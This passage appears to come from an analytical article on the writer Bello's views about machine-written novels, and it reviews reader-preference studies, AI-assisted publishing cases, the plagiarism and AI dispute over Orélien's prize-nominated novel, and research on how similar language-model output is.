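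Compatibilist philosophers would say that Bello misidentifies what makes a choice free. They consider a choice free if it comes from a person's own reasons and nobody forces it, even if those reasons have causes that go back to childhood. Two identical people could then make the same decision every time and both be free. Compatibilists would worry less about this imaginary pair than about an addict who wants to stop and can't, because the addict's judgement no longer controls what he does.

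Bello told Gauthier that he feels great empathy for addicts, sex offenders, and others who spend their lives struggling with urges that are mostly too strong for them. He said "mostly" deliberately, because he wants to believe that individual will still plays some part.

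## Bello's views on novels written by machines

A language model chooses each word partly by chance from the likely next words, so the same request can produce a different story each time. Bello discussed these models with Gauthier a few months after ChatGPT came out. He was sure they would get better at telling stories, but much less sure that anybody would want to read the results. He called himself "très modeste" (very modest) on the subject because parts of it still escaped him, even after all his reading for *Ada*.

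### Whole novels

On Remarquable, Bello said he had no doubt that ChatGPT would write longer stories "très vite" ("very soon"), as other programs already had. He expected whole novels "un jour" ("one day"), and wondered how anyone would sell them and who would read them.

That day came quickly. In "The New Fabio Is Claude" (2026), Alexandra Alter of *The New York Times* described a romance writer, Coral Hart, who used AI to produce more than 200 novels in 2025 and self-published them on Amazon. Together they sold about 50,000 copies, an average of fewer than 250 each. Ada's makers wanted 100,000 readers for a single romance. Bello was right to ask about readers, since finding them proved harder than producing the novels.

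Traditional publishers have moved more slowly. Jonniaux (2026), in *Robert Laffont va publier un premier roman écrit à l'IA*, reported on 5 November that Robert Laffont, a leading Paris house, would publish a novel that began as a machine-generated draft. The author is evidently Sébastien Bailly, who had described his method to Quebec journalists the week before in *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l’IA, en toute transparence* (Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux, 2026). He said he had quickly generated about twenty chapters to see what was possible and found them "abnormally good", meaning not excellent but not bad. With his publisher's permission, he then worked on them for six months, longer than his previous novel had taken. The book is due in early 2027.

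Whether this will count as machine-written fiction depends on how many of the generated sentences survive, and six months is long enough to replace them all. The book is a better answer to another question from the same interview. Gauthier asked Bello whether novelists could work with machines as a team, as players do in a form of chess that the champion Garry Kasparov promoted after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue.

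Bello thought the partnership was obvious for non-fiction, where a program could do the research. At the time, ChatGPT made embarrassing factual mistakes and could not consult recent web pages. He expected that to change, and chatbots now search the web routinely. He found fiction a harder case. Bailly had the machine write the first draft, the stage Bello always dreaded, and kept the editing, which Bello enjoyed. Bello might have been happier working this way, but Bailly's evidence suggests he would not have finished any sooner.

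### A creation without a creator

One of Bello's first questions while working on *Ada* was whether the public could get excited about "une création sans créateur" ("a creation without a creator"). He told Gauthier that a writer's novels carry readers away by letting them share one person's way of seeing the world for 100 or 1,000 pages, and that he expected a machine's novels to lack this.

A story can move people without a human author, since readers already cry over characters who never existed. Bello doubted whether readers would feel attached to a machine that wrote one, but he left open whether they might come to feel empathy for a program.

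For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had graduates of creative-writing programmes and three chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some trained writers and others members of the public, compared the passages in pairs without knowing whether a person or a chatbot had written each one.

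When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favours the humans. The other readers had no consistent preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred its passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

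In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated Stories* (2025), Martin Abel and Reed Johnson looked at what happens when readers know, or think they know, whether AI wrote a story. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave it to about 650 people. They told half that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Everybody read the same text, so any difference between the groups came from what they were told about the author.

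People who believed AI had written the story found it more predictable, less authentic and less evocative than those who believed a person had written it. Abel and Johnson also stopped everyone halfway through and asked how much of their payment they would give up to read the ending, or how long they would spend copying out text for it. The two groups offered about the same, but nearly 40% of the participants still said they would pay less for a story if AI had written it.

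Bello was right that readers think less of a story when it has no human author, though they may still want to finish it. Neither experiment tests the attachment he had in mind, which forms over several books. Wanting to know how one short story ends doesn't show that a reader would buy the writer's next novel.

### The dispute over *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), follows a man who leaves gang-ridden Haiti and crosses several countries to reach Canada. Orélien, a Canadian writer born in Haiti, left after the 2010 earthquake and has said he based the story on his own experience. In September 2026 the book won the Prix du Roman Fnac, awarded by a French bookshop chain. Jonniaux (2026) reports in *Polémique* that an accusation that AI had written much of the book came within hours. An account on X named "Balance ton Claude"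 (roughly "Rat on your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) had run excerpts through Pangram, a program that tries to detect machine-written text, and announced that AI had written them almost entirely.

On 25 September the Goncourt Academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, removed the novel from its longlist. The academy said its role was to honour literature written by humans, and cited researchers and journalists who thought AI had very probably produced most of the book. Different detectors gave different results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. But a month later Philippe Claudel, the academy's president, said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that everything pointed to the same conclusion, whichever detector one used.

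Agreement among detectors can't settle the matter, because they rely on style and may all make the same mistake. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and his colleagues, the best detectors flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbot passages but only 3% of those from the specially trained model.

Orélien denies that a machine generated any sentence of the novel. He says he began it in 2017, finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI for research. He called the campaign against him racially motivated. The bestselling novelist Marc Levy defended him in RTL's *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026), calling the account racist and its anonymous accusations cowardly.

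Orélien promised a file that would prove he had written the book. A draft verifiably from 2019 would have been strong evidence, because no program of that time could have written a publishable novel. He could still have rewritten the draft with a chatbot afterwards, though. After a few weeks his Canadian publisher, Boréal, announced that he had stopped work on the file.

Boréal then had outside analysts examine successive versions of the manuscript. According to MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence* (2026), Boréal announced on 21 October that data stored in some of the files pointed to AI use during the writing. It will not reprint the novel or publish Orélien again. It also said it did not know how much AI had contributed and would probably never find out. The accusation is therefore partly supported. The files contradict Orélien's account if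 the analysts read them correctly, but nobody has shown that AI wrote most of the book.

The plagiarism is better established. Journalists found that a newspaper column Orélien published in 2013 was almost entirely a translation of an article in *The Philippine Star*, and that his 2010 novella borrowed phrases from another book. He admitted plagiarism in some of his early work and apologised for what he called mistakes of his youth. The plagiarism makes it harder to take his word about the novel, but it is not evidence that he used a chatbot a decade later.

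The public was less troubled than the academy. By 30 September the novel had sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout comment il a été écrit* (2026). The title means roughly "If the book is good, who cares how it was written?" Some buyers no doubt shared that view, but others may have been curious about the scandal or believed Orélien.

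Readers were buying a refugee's novel about a refugee, not a book presented as having no creator. The accusation that a machine had written it mattered so much because it threatened the connection between the author and his book. Orélien said that by attributing his text to a machine, his accusers had called into question his humanity as well as his status as a writer. The novel never won the Goncourt, though some later reports say it did.

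### Writing the same book again

Bello's most original argument comes from his use of ChatGPT. He noticed that if he asked it the same question twice, the second answer might contain the same facts but be worded so differently that another person could have written it. He imagined asking Ada for a romance on Monday and another on Tuesday and getting two unrelated books. For Bello this is "le contraire du créateur" ("the opposite of the creator"), because a real author writes the same romance every time, with slightly different characters but the same themes and obsessions.

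Bello believes that people write to find out who they are, and that a writer finds readers when people recognise themselves in his obsessions but lack the talent to express them. His career fits this view well. He wrote about forged or unreliable documents for more than twenty years, then took up a register of humanity that he knew would be full of errors.

The description of the machine has held up less well. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer, and compared the answers of many models. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. The wording varied, as Bello had noticed, but the idea hardly did. Each model repeated its own ideas, and models from rival companies produced similar ones.

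The same thing happens with plots. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Weijia Xu and colleagues asked a model to continue well-known stories many times. One was Franz Kafka's "Give It Up!", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way and the policeman laughs at him. In the model's versions, the policeman kept giving directions, and very often the same ones.

This is partly because a model learns which words usually come next, and "a river" is a safe way to continue "time is". Companies then train the model on people's ratings, which favours answers that most raters like. So a romance written on Monday and one written on Tuesday would probably have more in common than Bello supposed.

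A metaphor that 25 models share would still not be an obsession, at least as Bello uses the word, because an obsession sets a writer apart. Nobody else of his generation wrote a murder mystery as 48 documents about jigsaw puzzles. An obsession also puts some readers off, which may be why one critic found *Éloge de la pièce manquante* too closed a world. Jiang and her colleagues found that the programs used to grade models' answers match human judgement less well where people's tastes differ. Training with such graders would tend to remove the qualities that make some readers devoted and others impatient.

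The specially trained ChatGPT is a harder case for Bello. It had been trained on everything a given author had published, and trained readers judged its passages more faithful to that author's style than the human imitations. Such a model might well write the same romance every time, but its obsession would come from somebody else, and a 450-word passage is too short to show whether it could do anything new with that obsession. Bello's authors learn something about themselves from one book to the next, and a model has no obvious way to do that by imitating their finished works.

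### Inventing an author

Bello saw a way around the problem by inventing authors. ChatGPT could write hard-boiled crime novels as "Derek Williams", and another compartment of its "brain" could write romances as "Marie Collins". Somebody would then give each a life story and a profile. He did not say who would do this, and he did not know whether readers would accept this.

Coral Hart has already done something close to this. According to Alter, she published under 21 pen names, so her output looked like the work of many writers. Romance readers are used to pen names, but they usually assume that one person wrote the sentences. Hart was both author and publisher, so no publishing house invented a novelist in her case.

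The Italian publisher Tlon did invent an author, though for a work of philosophy, *Ipnocrazia* ("Hypnocracy"), which argues that power now works by flooding people with competing stories. Tlon credited it to Jianwei Xun, supposedly a philosopher from Hong Kong. In April 2025, after newspapers outside Italy had taken up Xun's ideas, the magazine *L'Espresso* revealed that he did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, a founder of Tlon, had produced the book in dialogue with two chatbots and presented himself as its translator. Five years earlier, Bello had likewise presented himself as the translator of a novel by Vlad Eisinger, though he had written it without a machine.

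Readers have followed invented novelists for much longer than that. An American company invented "Carolyn Keene", whose name has been on the Nancy Drew mysteries since 1930, and hired a succession of ghostwriters to write the books. The company gave them outlines and kept the heroine and the formula constant, which supplied some of the continuity Bello expects from an author. Young readers did not need to know much about Keene, but they had no reason to suspect she wasn't real.

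Derek Williams and Marie Collins would need more than different names to seem like different novelists. If both ran on the same model with only different instructions, their writing would probably have the same habits, and a reader who tried both might notice the same river in each. Separate training could give each a distinct style, as it did for the ChatGPT that imitated award-winning authors. If readers then discovered that machines had written the books, Abel and Johnson's results suggest that they would think less of them. Bello said he didn't know whether readers would also stop buying them.
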